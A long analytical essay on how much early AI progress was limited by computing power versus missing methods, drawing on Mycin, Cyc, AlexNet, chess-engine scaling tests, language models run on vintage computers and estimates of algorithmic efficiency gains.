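In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues tested Mycin on ten cases of meningitis. Eight outside specialists rated the treatments chosen by Mycin and nine human prescribers, without knowing who had chosen which. They judged 65 per cent of Mycin's choices acceptable. The five specialists at Stanford scored between 42.5 and 62.5 per cent, and a medical student scored 30. Each prescriber received 80 ratings, and Mycin led the best specialist by only two, so the safer conclusion is that it matched the specialists.

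A machine of about 1 MIPS or less could therefore do one difficult expert task as well as the experts. Yet doctors never used Mycin in practice. McCarthy (1983) asked specialists whether it should be sold on cassettes for doctors' microcomputers, and none of the objections he reports in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* was about speed. Some specialists wanted a way to keep it up to date. For example, Legionnaires' disease was understood only after Mycin was finished, and when a user typed in a bacterium that wasn't in the program, it displayed "unrecognized response". Others thought it unsafe because it could not detect when a case was outside its competence.

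In McCarthy's example, a doctor tells Mycin that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, and it recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of fluid loss first. To avoid this mistake, a program would have to represent the fact that the illness continues while the drug takes effect. McCarthy considered representing such simultaneous events a major unsolved problem. He called programs like Mycin "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond their original purpose and usually could not detect when they had reached their limits.

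McCarthy thought it unclear whether Mycin itself needed common sense, since a doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea, but he was surer that other kinds of program did. He also described a limitation that a faster processor would not have fixed. Mycin had no concept of a patient, so it could not compare one case with another and could not easily learn from experience.

Companies that bought expert systems in the 1980s found them expensive to maintain. One of the most successful, Digital Equipment Corporation's XCON, checked that a customer's order included all the parts a computer needed. New products kept making old rules wrong, and Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in 1987 that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year.

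The market for Lisp machines collapsed in the same year, and Lisp Machines, Inc., the main rival of Symbolics, went bankrupt. The immediate cause was that Sun's workstations had overtaken the special hardware and cost much less, though popular histories often count the collapse as a failure of AI. A shortage of computing power can hardly explain the collapse, since computing power had just become cheaper for these companies' customers.

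Lenat started Cyc in 1984 in Austin, Texas, to overcome brittleness by entering common sense by hand. By one estimate it came to hold some 30 million statements and took about 2,000 person-years of work, ten times what he and Feigenbaum had thought a program would need before it could learn by reading. It found commercial uses, but it never became able to teach itself from books. Over four decades the computers that ran it became many thousands of times faster, so its disappointing results are good evidence that expert systems needed more than speed.

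Language models have since acquired a great deal of common sense by training on text, without anyone writing it down as rules. A current model can explain why a cholera patient needs fluids before anything else. Lenat was right that the programs of the 1980s had too little knowledge and that a faster processor would not have given them more. But training such a model takes vastly more computing than any laboratory had in 1984, so the programs lacked knowledge partly because the hardware was inadequate.

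## Old methods on new computers, new methods on old computers

The early projects had both slow machines and weak methods, so historians cannot always tell how much each held them back. Engineers can test the two causes separately by running an old method on a fast machine, or a new method on a slow one, and seeing how much of the modern result they get. If the old method does well as soon as it runs on a fast machine, its inventors mainly lacked speed. If the new method does well on the old machine, researchers of the time mainly lacked the method.

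A new method on an old machine tests the running claim directly, because it shows what the machine could have done with a better program. It is weaker evidence about the development claim, since researchers may have needed years of experiments on fast machines to find that program.

### Neural networks from 1986 to 2012

Back-propagation is the best-known old method that needed new computers. It adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates its invention to 1963, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. In 1989, Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs used it to train a convolutional network that read handwritten zip codes. Most parts of a modern image-recognition network existed by then, but most AI researchers did not take networks with many layers seriously until the 2010s.

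Graphics processors made training neural networks much faster. Manufacturers designed them for video games, which repeat the same simple arithmetic for many pixels at once, and training a network also consists mostly of simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng reported that a graphics processor trained large networks up to 70 times as fast as an ordinary dual-core processor. For a network of 100 million weights, that cut the time from several weeks to about a day.

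The cleanest test came a year later, in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010). Dan Cireșan and colleagues used plain back-propagation, without convolution, to train networks with many layers and many neurons. They used graphics cards and slightly deformed copies of the training images. Their error rate on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, was 0.35 per cent, the lowest up to then. Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of Cireșan's co-authors, credits the result mainly to computing power in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013).

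The group's next paper, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), shows how much computing power that was. Training one network took more than 10^15 weight updates, at up to 7.5 × 10^9 a second, or about 37 hours at that speed. A standard microprocessor was more than 50 times slower and would have needed at least eleven weeks. Each update takes about six FLOPs: two to compute the network's answer, two to pass the error back and two to change the weight. The total is about 6 × 10^15 FLOP, which would take 190 years on a machine that does a million FLOP/s, so nobody in the 1980s could have learned by experiment that plain back-propagation was good enough.

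AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton built at Toronto in 2012, convinced the rest of the field. It competed on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that programs had to sort into 1,000 categories. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right category for 15.3 per cent of the images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. It had 60 million weights, and training it took five to six days on two gaming graphics cards.

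AlexNet is a less pure test than the digit networks because its data and some of its methods were new. Its design was close to LeCun's, but its neurons used a simpler rule, replacing negative totals with zero, which made training several times faster. It also used dropout, which switches off half the neurons in some layers at random for each example so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. Fei-Fei Li's group had collected the photographs from the web and paid people online to label them, which nobody could have done in 1989.

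AlexNet's training computation follows from its size. One image takes about 0.7 billion multiplications, each with an addition, and training takes about three times as much arithmetic as producing an answer. The network went through 1.2 million images about 90 times:

1.4 × 10^9 FLOP × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 images × 90 passes ≈ 5 × 10^17 FLOP

LeCun's network needed far less computation to train, about 6 × 10^10 FLOP. This estimate is based on the network doing about 64,000 multiplications per image and processing 167,693 images during training, according to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who rebuilt it in 2022. The table shows how long each network would have taken to train on a machine that did a million FLOP/s and on the Cray X-MP supercomputer of 1982, running at its peak of 4 × 10^8 FLOP/s.

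| Network | Year | Training computation | At 10^6 FLOP/s | Cray X-MP at its peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's digit reader | 1989 | 6 × 10^10 FLOP | 18 hours | under 3 minutes |
| Plain network for digits | 2011 | 6 × 10^15 FLOP | 190 years | 6 months |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 5 × 10^17 FLOP | 16,000 years | 40 years |

These are best cases. LeCun's group trained its network for three days on a Sun workstation of about 10 MIPS, which means the machine ran at only about 250,000 FLOP/s. At that efficiency, a 1-MIPS machine would have needed a month. A Cray is much better suited to training than to running Lisp, because training consists of long, regular calculations, but AlexNet's weights alone take up 240 megabytes, thirty times the memory of a Cray-1.

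### What held neural networks back

In later lectures, Hinton gave four reasons why back-propagation had disappointed people in the 1980s. The labelled datasets were thousands of times too small and the computers were millions of times too slow. Researchers had also chosen the starting weights badly and used the wrong rule for a neuron's output.

The figure for computers fits the record well. AlexNet took about eight million times as much computation to train as LeCun's digit reader, in about twice the time, so its hardware was effectively about four million times as fast. Correcting the two mistakes in method needed much less computation, and researchers could have tested the corrections on small networks.

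Sutskever gave a similar account in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that researchers in the 1990s had fairly good ideas, but their computers allowed only very small demonstrations that convinced nobody, so "the bottleneck was compute". This is the development claim in almost its original form. He added that a convincing demonstration doesn't need the largest computer available. AlexNet used two graphics processors, and no experiment in the 2017 paper on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used more than 64. Sutskever has an interest in this second point because he runs a company whose rivals own far more computers.

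A record-breaking digit reader was probably possible in the late 1980s for someone with one of the fastest computers and enough confidence in back-propagation to devote months of machine time to it. At 3 × 10^9 FLOP/s, the Connection Machine of 1987 would have trained a network like Cireșan's in a little over three weeks, though AlexNet would have taken more than five years. Few programs reached that speed, and the machine's owners had other uses for it.

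Hooker's essay helps explain why nobody made that bet. Hooker calls the problem a "hardware lottery", in which an idea wins because it suits the available machines and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. The narrow channel between processor and memory, which Brooks also blamed, makes ordinary computers slow at the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need. Researchers had called for massively parallel machines since the early 1980s, but companies and governments built most of their special hardware for logic programs. AI students also learned Lisp and Prolog, which suited logic but made neural networks awkward to write, and Hooker finds no clearly suitable language for neural networks before Matlab in 1992.

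Even in 2012, using the wrong kind of machine could greatly increase the number of processors a task needed. That year Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

Moravec wanted more power, while Hooker argues that, with the same amount of power, one idea can succeed and another fail depending on which suits the machine. Hooker's account weakens the missing-theory explanation, because researchers may reject a good theory after testing it on a machine that doesn't suit it. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, also says that the available hardware and software greatly influenced research on neural networks.

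Hooker overstates the case in places. She claims that training networks with several layers on ordinary processors "simply wasn't possible", but LeCun's group did it in 1989. Governments also paid for the logic machines of the 1980s because leading researchers believed in logic, so the bad hardware was partly a result of the prevailing theory rather than luck. Hooker admits that it is hard to know how an idea would have fared on other hardware.

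The same argument applies to current research. Capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to correct weaknesses in convolutional networks, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed for transformers could lead researchers to neglect methods that might be better in the long run.

### A 1989 network with modern methods

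Karpathy's reconstruction of LeCun's digit reader tests both halves of the question on one program. The original network had about 1,000 neurons and 9,760 weights, and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. Karpathy's laptop did the three days of training in 90 seconds, about 3,000 times as fast, but the extra speed did not make the network more accurate. The reconstruction made 82 errors on 2,007 test images, compared with 102 in the original paper. This difference probably means little, because the original images seem to be lost and Karpathy used shrunken digits from MNIST instead.

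Karpathy then kept the network's size and the number of training images fixed and added modern techniques one at a time. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Change | Passes through the training images | Errors in 2,007 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 82 | 4.1% |
| A measure of error designed for choosing between categories | 23 | 87 | 4.4% |
| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting weights | 23 | 72 | 3.6% |
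| Shifting images by up to one point | 60 | 43 | 2.2% |
| Dropout and AlexNet's rule for neurons | 80 | 32 | 1.6% |

Together the changes removed about 60 per cent of the errors, and the finished network ran as fast as before. Training took nearly four times as long, so it would have taken almost 12 days in 1989. The true gain may be slightly smaller, because Karpathy judged every change on the same test images.

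This is good evidence for the missing-theory explanation. Someone in 1989 could have thought of shifting each image by a point, and the Sun workstation could have handled the extra training. But Karpathy could find out what worked much more easily than a researcher in 1989. The five runs in the table take about a quarter of an hour on the laptop and about four weeks on the Sun, and a researcher who did not already know which changes helped would have needed many more runs.

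More data also helped. With 50,000 images, about seven times as many, the unmodified network made 54 errors, and with all the modern techniques it made 24. Karpathy says the extra data costs money to label but doesn't slow the network when it runs. Training is slower, though. A hundred passes through 50,000 images is 30 times the original training, and would have taken about three months on the Sun.

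After that, improvements were harder to find. Many later inventions help only in much larger networks, and a transformer shrunk to the same size did worse than the convolutional network. Karpathy concluded that if he had travelled back to 1989, he would eventually have needed a bigger computer to improve the system further.

### Chess programs on old and new processors

Chess gives more precise results because players have ratings. A player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about 75%, counting a draw as half a win. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Michael Hippke (2020) tested Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016, by playing it against copies of itself that could search fewer positions. He then matched the number of positions to the speeds of old processors. Stockfish dropped to Kasparov's level, about 2,850, at 68 MIPS. A 486 desktop processor sold in 1994 ran at 70 MIPS.

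Moravec had calculated that an ordinary computer would need about 3 million MIPS to keep up with Deep Blue, or 44,000 times as much. McCarthy said that Deep Blue did many millions of times as much computation as it needed. He was therefore right that it did more than it needed, and may be right about how much more if better programs are still to come. The result also removes most of the support Deep Blue gave to high estimates of the brain's computing power.

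In 2021, Hippke repeated the test in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, using speeds people had measured by running Stockfish on old processors. A 386 from 1989 searched about 1,000 positions a second, and a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 searched about 6,200. The table gives some of the ratings, with the thinking time each machine would need per move.

| Positions searched per move | Rating | Time on the 386 | Time on the Pentium |
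|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | 4.9 hours | 47 minutes |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 18 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 137,000 | 2,977 | 2.3 minutes | 22 seconds |
| 68,000 | 2,802 | 68 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 17,000 | 2,439 | 17 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 4 seconds | under 1 second |

Hippke concluded that Stockfish running on a 1997 home computer would have matched Kasparov, while the programs actually available for home computers did not match him until about 2006. Better methods were therefore worth about ten years of faster hardware. His figures could support a gap of about 17 years, because Kasparov and Deep Blue had about three minutes per move, and with that much time Stockfish reaches a rating of nearly 3,000 even on a 386.

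Neither date is exact. The ratings come from games between programs and may not match human ratings. Hippke thinks the computer speeds he assigned to years before 2000 could be off by a factor of a few. He also did not limit the program's memory to what old machines had, though memory seems to make little difference.

By the same figures, a 1-MIPS machine of the early 1980s, about a tenth as fast as the 386, would search about 18,000 positions in three minutes and play at a rating of about 2,440, the level of a very strong master. The best home-computer program of 1984 was rated 1,631. But at 22 seconds a move, the 1-MIPS machine would search only about 2,200 positions, and its rating would fall below 1,900. Hippke also found that modern methods have less of an advantage on very slow machines, because a program that examines few positions gains little from choosing them well.

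In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke tried the reverse experiment, running an old program on a new machine. Rebel 6, from a family of programs that was among the strongest of the 1980s and 1990s, played a current Stockfish on the same modern computer and lost all 1,000 games. Faster hardware alone did not make Rebel competitive with Stockfish, but a score of zero doesn't measure how far behind it was.

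Hippke compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of the chess engine Stockfish. The older one needed 32 times as much computation to play equally well. Good home processors became about eight times as fast over those years. That speedup closed 30 to 50 per cent of the rating gap, and better methods account for the rest. He tested only games of 30 seconds or less per side, and the split between hardware and methods could differ at tournament speed.

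These results weaken the running claim for chess, since a machine far smaller than Deep Blue could have played as well with a better program. The development claim still stands, because programmers found many of Stockfish's improvements by playing thousands of quick games after each change. A thousand one-minute games take about 17 hours on a 2020 PC that searches 7.8 million positions a second. The 1995 Pentium would have needed more than two years to search as many positions. Programmers then could have tested with shallower searches, but a change that helps a shallow search does not always help a deep one.

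Chess programs that evaluate positions with large neural networks lose more strength on slow machines. Leela Chess Zero reaches a rating of about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, and Stockfish 8 reaches the same rating with half the computation.

### Language models on vintage computers

Since 2024 hobbyists have been running small language models on old machines. These models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and their size is measured in parameters, which are mostly weights. Most of the demonstrations use models that Karpathy trained on simple children's stories, the smallest of which has 260,000 parameters. Hackaday's *LLM Ported To The C64, Kinda* (2025) describes a version that runs on the Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982, but needs 2 megabytes of added memory.

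Yeo (2025) timed the same models on a series of PCs. With the smallest model, a 66 MHz 486 from the early 1990s produced about two tokens a second, and a 200 MHz Pentium from 1996 produced about 15. The Pentium took more than two seconds per token with a 15-million-parameter model. In EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98*, a Pentium II ran that larger model at about one token a second. EXO Labs estimated that the same machine would take 108 seconds per token with Llama 3.2 1B, a general-purpose model from Meta with about 1.2 billion parameters.

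*Soul Player C64* (adunk, 2026) runs a transformer with 25,000 parameters on an unmodified Commodore 64. The model takes about a minute per token and writes broken sentences, so it is too small to usefully test what the machine could do with language.

Larger models would run very slowly on an early-1980s machine. A model does about two FLOPs per parameter for each token, so Llama 3.2 1B, with 1.2 billion parameters, needs about 2.4 × 10^9 FLOPs per token. At a million FLOP/s, that takes 40 minutes. An English word averages about one and a third tokens, so each word would take 53 minutes and a 100-word answer nearly four days.

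A real 1-MIPS machine would be slower. Yeo's 486 could execute roughly 50 million instructions a second but did only about a million FLOP/s on the smallest model. Scaling down from that measurement gives the longer times in the table. Careful programming would recover some of the loss. The training computation in the last column is six FLOPs per parameter per token, based on one pass through about half a billion tokens for the story models and Meta's figure of up to 9 trillion tokens for Llama.

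| Model | Memory at one byte per parameter | Time per token on a 1-MIPS machine | Training on a Cray X-MP at its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest story model, 260,000 parameters | 0.26 MB | 0.5 to 24 seconds | 3 weeks |
| Larger story model, 15 million | 15 MB | 30 seconds to 23 minutes | 3.6 years |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 1.2 billion | 1.2 GB | 40 minutes to 31 hours | 5 million years |

The smallest model would fit in the memory of a PDP-10. Llama 3.2 1B would need 150 times as much memory as a VAX-11/780 could hold, though a large disk unit of the early 1980s could store it. The computer would then have to read the whole model from disk for every token. On a VAX this would hardly matter, because the arithmetic takes longer. A Cray X-MP could do the arithmetic for a word in 8 seconds, but reading from a disk at 3 megabytes a second would raise the time to about nine minutes.

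Llama 3.2 1B makes many mistakes and is far from human-level ability, so it does not refute the running claim. But it can hold a simple conversation on almost any subject, which no program of 1980 could do. People speak two or three words a second, and a 1-MIPS machine would run the model roughly ten thousand times too slowly to keep up, or several hundred thousand times too slowly at the 486's efficiency. Even the larger figure is far below the factor of a hundred million that Moravec derived from the brain. An institution with a Cray could have run the model, though slowly, and it would have been the best conversational program in the world at the time.

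A Cray could not have trained that program, because the training would have taken five million years and Meta also used two much larger models to help. The story models depend on modern hardware less obviously, because large language models wrote the children's stories they learned from, following instructions that kept the vocabulary simple. A researcher in 1982 had no large machine-readable collection of real children's books to use instead, and real books are more varied, which makes them harder for a small model to learn.

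Training was also possible for very small tasks. Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) reports that a developer called Damien trained a transformer on a PDP-11, a common minicomputer of the 1970s. The network in *ATTN/11*, which Damien wrote under the name dbrll, has 1,216 parameters. It learned to reverse a string of eight digits perfectly in five and a half minutes, within 32 kilobytes of memory.

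The first version, in Fortran, would have taken about six and a half hours. Choosing a separate learning rate for each part of the network cut that to two and a half hours. Rewriting the program in assembly language, with whole-number arithmetic instead of floating point, accounted for most of the remaining speedup. Damien worked out the design on a modern computer first, with some help from AI tools, and knew from the start that transformers work.

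A researcher who had thought of the transformer in 1976 could therefore have tested it, but the test would have impressed nobody, since any programmer could reverse eight digits with a few lines of code. The test would have been an extreme case of the small, unconvincing demonstrations that Sutskever described. To show that transformers could handle language, the researcher would have needed a computer thousands of times faster and a large collection of text.

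Back-propagation could have been demonstrated on an easier problem. In a 1969 book, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a network with a single layer of adjustable weights cannot learn XOR, which is true when one of two inputs is true but not both. Some dendrites compute the same function. Many people gave up on neural networks because of this proof. Damien's earlier program, Xortran, learns XOR by back-propagation on an IBM 1130, a computer from 1965. The necessary hardware therefore existed four years before Minsky and Papert's book, but back-propagation did not become popular until 1986.

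## How much of AI progress comes from computing power and how much from algorithms

Swapping old and new programs shows what methods and machines each contributed to one task. To divide progress across a whole field, researchers choose a fixed level of performance and track how much computation programs need to reach it. If a 2019 program matches a 2012 program with a tenth of the training compute, algorithms have become ten times as efficient. Researchers multiply this gain by the growth in the computation that developers use, and call the result growth in effective compute:

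effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

In an example from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), the largest training runs of 2018 used 300,000 times as much computation as those of 2012, and methods had become about 25 times as efficient. Together, these gains increased effective compute by a factor of 7.5 million. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add, algorithms account for about 20 per cent of this growth (log 25 ÷ log 7.5 million ≈ 0.2) and computing power for about 80 per cent.

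Hernandez and Brown first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with far more computing power. They dropped the question because nobody can observe the answer, though the argument about early AI depends on a question of that kind. They instead used effective compute, an estimate of how much more computation the old methods would have needed to match newer ones, assuming the old methods would have kept improving as they grew.

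### Estimates up to 2024

In 2013 Katja Grace compared gains from algorithms with gains from hardware in six areas, including chess, Go and physics simulation. Hernandez and Brown report that the gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from hardware. Grace suggested treating these figures as optimistic, partly because people pay more attention to problems on which progress is fast. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a later experiment on 3-SAT logic puzzles. Programs from 2019 running on computers from 1999 solved about as many puzzles as programs from the early 2000s running on computers from 2019.

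Hernandez and Brown measured algorithmic progress by training image classifiers from successive years until each matched AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, so the requirement halved every 16 months. Hardware improving at the rate of Moore's law would have given a factor of 11 over the same period. Training AlexNet would have taken 40 years on a Cray X-MP, a supercomputer from 1982, running at its peak speed. Matching its accuracy with 44 times less computation would have taken about 11 months. Seven years of better methods therefore brought AlexNet's accuracy almost within reach of the Cray, though they did not supply the million labelled photographs needed for training, and the people who found those methods were experimenting on graphics processors.

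The factor of 44 is probably too low as a measure of progress in vision. It leaves out the advances that made AlexNet possible, and AlexNet's accuracy soon became easy to match. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, instead fitted a statistical model and found that the computing power required halved about every nine months. They attributed 25 to 70 per cent of the gains to algorithms, 30 to 55 per cent to computing power and 10 to 30 per cent to data. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a well-known AI forecast went wrong largely because it relied on the slower AlexNet rate.

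Ho and colleagues applied a similar method to language models. They collected scores for how well about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard texts, along with each model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. They fitted a formula in which errors fall as models and datasets grow, and each year has the same effect as enlarging both by a fixed percentage. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given score halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

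At that rate, methods would have become 22,000 times as efficient between 2014 and 2023, while training compute grew about a millionfold. Ho and colleagues also calculated that larger models and datasets accounted for 60 to 95 per cent of the reduction in the models' errors, and algorithms for 5 to 40 per cent. They were cautious about the 22,000 figure because their data did not directly show a gain that large, and because some methods might help only in large models.

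### Recent rates

Estimates since then differ in what they hold fixed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the falling price of running openly available models and removes the part of the fall due to cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on one scale, then tracks the training compute needed to reach a given point on it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, fits a line for each level of ability through the models that set successive records for reaching it with the least computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computation needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 by 2026.

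In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, lead author of the 2024 study, reviewed the evidence and made a new best guess. It includes improvements in post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Ho said the guess could easily change.

| Source | What it tracks | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Training compute to match GPT-2 | about 2.5 times |
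| Ho and colleagues | Training compute to predict text equally well | about 3 times |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running a model of given ability | about 3 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute for a given score across many tests | about 6 times |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | about 10 times (80 per cent range 2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Least training compute for a given level of ability | about 60 times |

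Whether computing power or algorithms looks more important depends on which of these rates is used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. At that pace, algorithms account for 41 per cent of the growth in effective compute if efficiency triples each year, and 59 per cent if it rises tenfold. Across Epoch AI's range, their share is between 30 and 71 per cent.

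The algorithms' share could be lower still. The 2024 study assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods in a given year, which is false. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) made a rough first estimate that this kind of error might overstate the rate of algorithmic progress about ninefold. If so, a threefold annual gain would shrink to about 13 per cent a year, and the algorithms' share to about 7 per cent.

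### Gains that depend on scale

These calculations mostly assume that an efficiency gain is the same for models of every size, so a method that halves the computation for a small model would also halve it for a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption by training small language models with and without the main inventions of recent years. They started with the LSTM, a type of network that reads text one piece at a time and was standard before the transformer.

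Most of the inventions saved less than half the computation. Multiplying the separate savings gives a predicted gain of 21.7 times, but when Gundlach and colleagues applied the inventions together, they gained only 7.9 times. Even after adding published estimates for things they had not tested, such as better data, the total was below 100 times, far short of 22,000.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer. To reach a better one, it needed 29 times as much. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, and it grew at nearly the same rate when they removed the refinements that researchers had added since 2017. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a leading training run in 2023:

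| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352 times |
| A better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 times |
| Inventions that help equally at any scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

The first two rows make up 88 per cent of the total, measured in logarithms, and both depend on scale. The better balance between model size and training text came from a 2022 study showing that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they used, a mistake that matters little in small models and more in big ones.

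The exact numbers are not very reliable. Epoch AI points out that the experiments used less than 10^18 FLOP each, and less than 10^17 for LSTMs, so the trends extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Earlier figures from the same project implied a more than 20,000-fold gain at 10^23 FLOP. LSTMs might also do better if researchers spent years learning to scale them, as they have with transformers.

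The basic finding is more secure because others have found the same effect. Karpathy shrank a transformer to the size of LeCun's 1989 network, and the transformer did worse than the older design. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, trained small models at two sizes. Inventions they expected to help at any scale made training up to 3.5 times as efficient. Inventions they expected to help only at large scale made the smaller models worse and made little net difference to the larger ones.

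### Why the shares do not add up

If an invention's value depends on how much computation people use, no single division of the credit is correct. Suppose a new method is worth a factor of 10 on a training run of 10^16 FLOP and a factor of 1,000 on a run of 10^22 FLOP. A field moves from the old method and the small budget to the new method and the large one. Effective compute grows by a factor of 10^9 in total, but the split depends on which change we count first:

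| Order of the changes | Credit to computing power | Credit to the method | Method's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigger budget, then new method | 10^6 | 10^3 | 33% |
| New method, then bigger budget | 10^8 | 10 | 11% |

Both rows describe the same history. Ho and colleagues used the Shapley value, a technique from game theory, to average over the possible orders of the two changes. This method always produces a percentage, here 22, but that percentage doesn't measure what either change would have achieved alone.

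The annual rates may also count some growth in computing power as algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers trained the same kind of transformer with more computing power each year and invented nothing, efficiency measured against LSTMs would still rise by about 63 per cent a year. This is because the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with computing power. Efficiency would not rise at all if it were measured against an ordinary transformer.

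In Gundlach's experiments, a modern transformer was about 8 times as efficient as an LSTM at around 10^15 FLOP. A run of that size would have taken a Cray X-MP a month at its peak speed, and a machine running at a million FLOP/s would have needed 32 years. LeCun's digit reader used less than a ten-thousandth of that computation. Someone who thought of the transformer in 1985 would probably have seen a small gain or a loss with the computers of the time, and could reasonably have dropped the idea. In that case, the theory would have been missing partly because slow machines made good ideas look bad, as the development claim predicts. Slow machines would not explain every omission, though. The modern techniques Karpathy applied to a network of 1989 size removed most of its errors, and researchers of the time could have detected that improvement.

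### The computation that discovery takes

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, measured more directly how much computation it takes to find new methods. He listed 36 inventions used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, and added up the computation used in the experiments that introduced each one. The experiments in the 2017 transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which would have taken a Cray X-MP about 3,200 years.

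That is little computation by today's standards. About half of the inventions took no more computation than training GPT-2 once, and nine took almost none, because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. Barnett concluded that a limit on computing power alone would be unlikely to slow the search for algorithms dramatically. His totals leave out failed experiments and the later tests that showed an invention still worked in large models. On the other hand, researchers with less computing power would have designed smaller experiments, so the inventions may have needed less computation than his totals show. Even so, a gap of thousands of years would be hard to close with smaller experiments.

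Failed and exploratory runs seem to use most of the computation at a modern AI laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to the final training of released models. If early AI researchers needed a similar ratio, a machine just fast enough to train a working program would still have been about ten times too slow for the research needed to develop it.

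Hanson had complained that Moravec's model left out whether more researchers could have made up for slow machines. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this from the spending of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024, looking at how the companies changed their mix of staff and computing as relative prices changed.

Whitfill and Wu estimated that researchers could readily replace computing power when it was measured as a raw total, but could hardly replace it at all when it was measured as the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest model. The data are too limited to show which version is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. The second version seems closer to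 reality if the best methods show their value only at scale, because even a clever researcher then can't learn everything from small tests.

### Data, money and people

Dividing progress between computing power and algorithms also hides the contribution of data. If a model reaches the same score with less computation because its developers chose better training text, most studies count the gain as algorithmic progress. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that this had been happening for years, though he saw signs that new methods were starting to matter more.

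Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published model design and one public text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP each. Over those six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were largely independent.

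Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design mattered little. Many inventions kept training from breaking down as models grew, so their main value was to let researchers use more computation. Small experiments cannot measure that benefit. Careful selection of text may also matter less to a large model, which has room to learn from both good and poor material.

Some of the improvement in training data comes from computing power. Developers now train small models on text written by larger models, or teach them to imitate a larger model's answers. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of a larger model's ability with about 3 per cent of the larger model's training compute. Estimates usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model, so this counts as a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency. Researchers in 1985 could not have used this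 method because they had no larger model to copy.

Most of the growth in computing power came from higher spending. Computing power increased 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, while Moore's law alone would have produced about an 8-fold increase. The rest came mainly from companies buying more chips and running them in parallel. Because budgets rose much faster than hardware improved, the recent record only weakly supports Moravec's claim that AI improves as hardware does. It fits better with his complaint that AI researchers of the 1970s and 1980s couldn't afford the machines that already existed.

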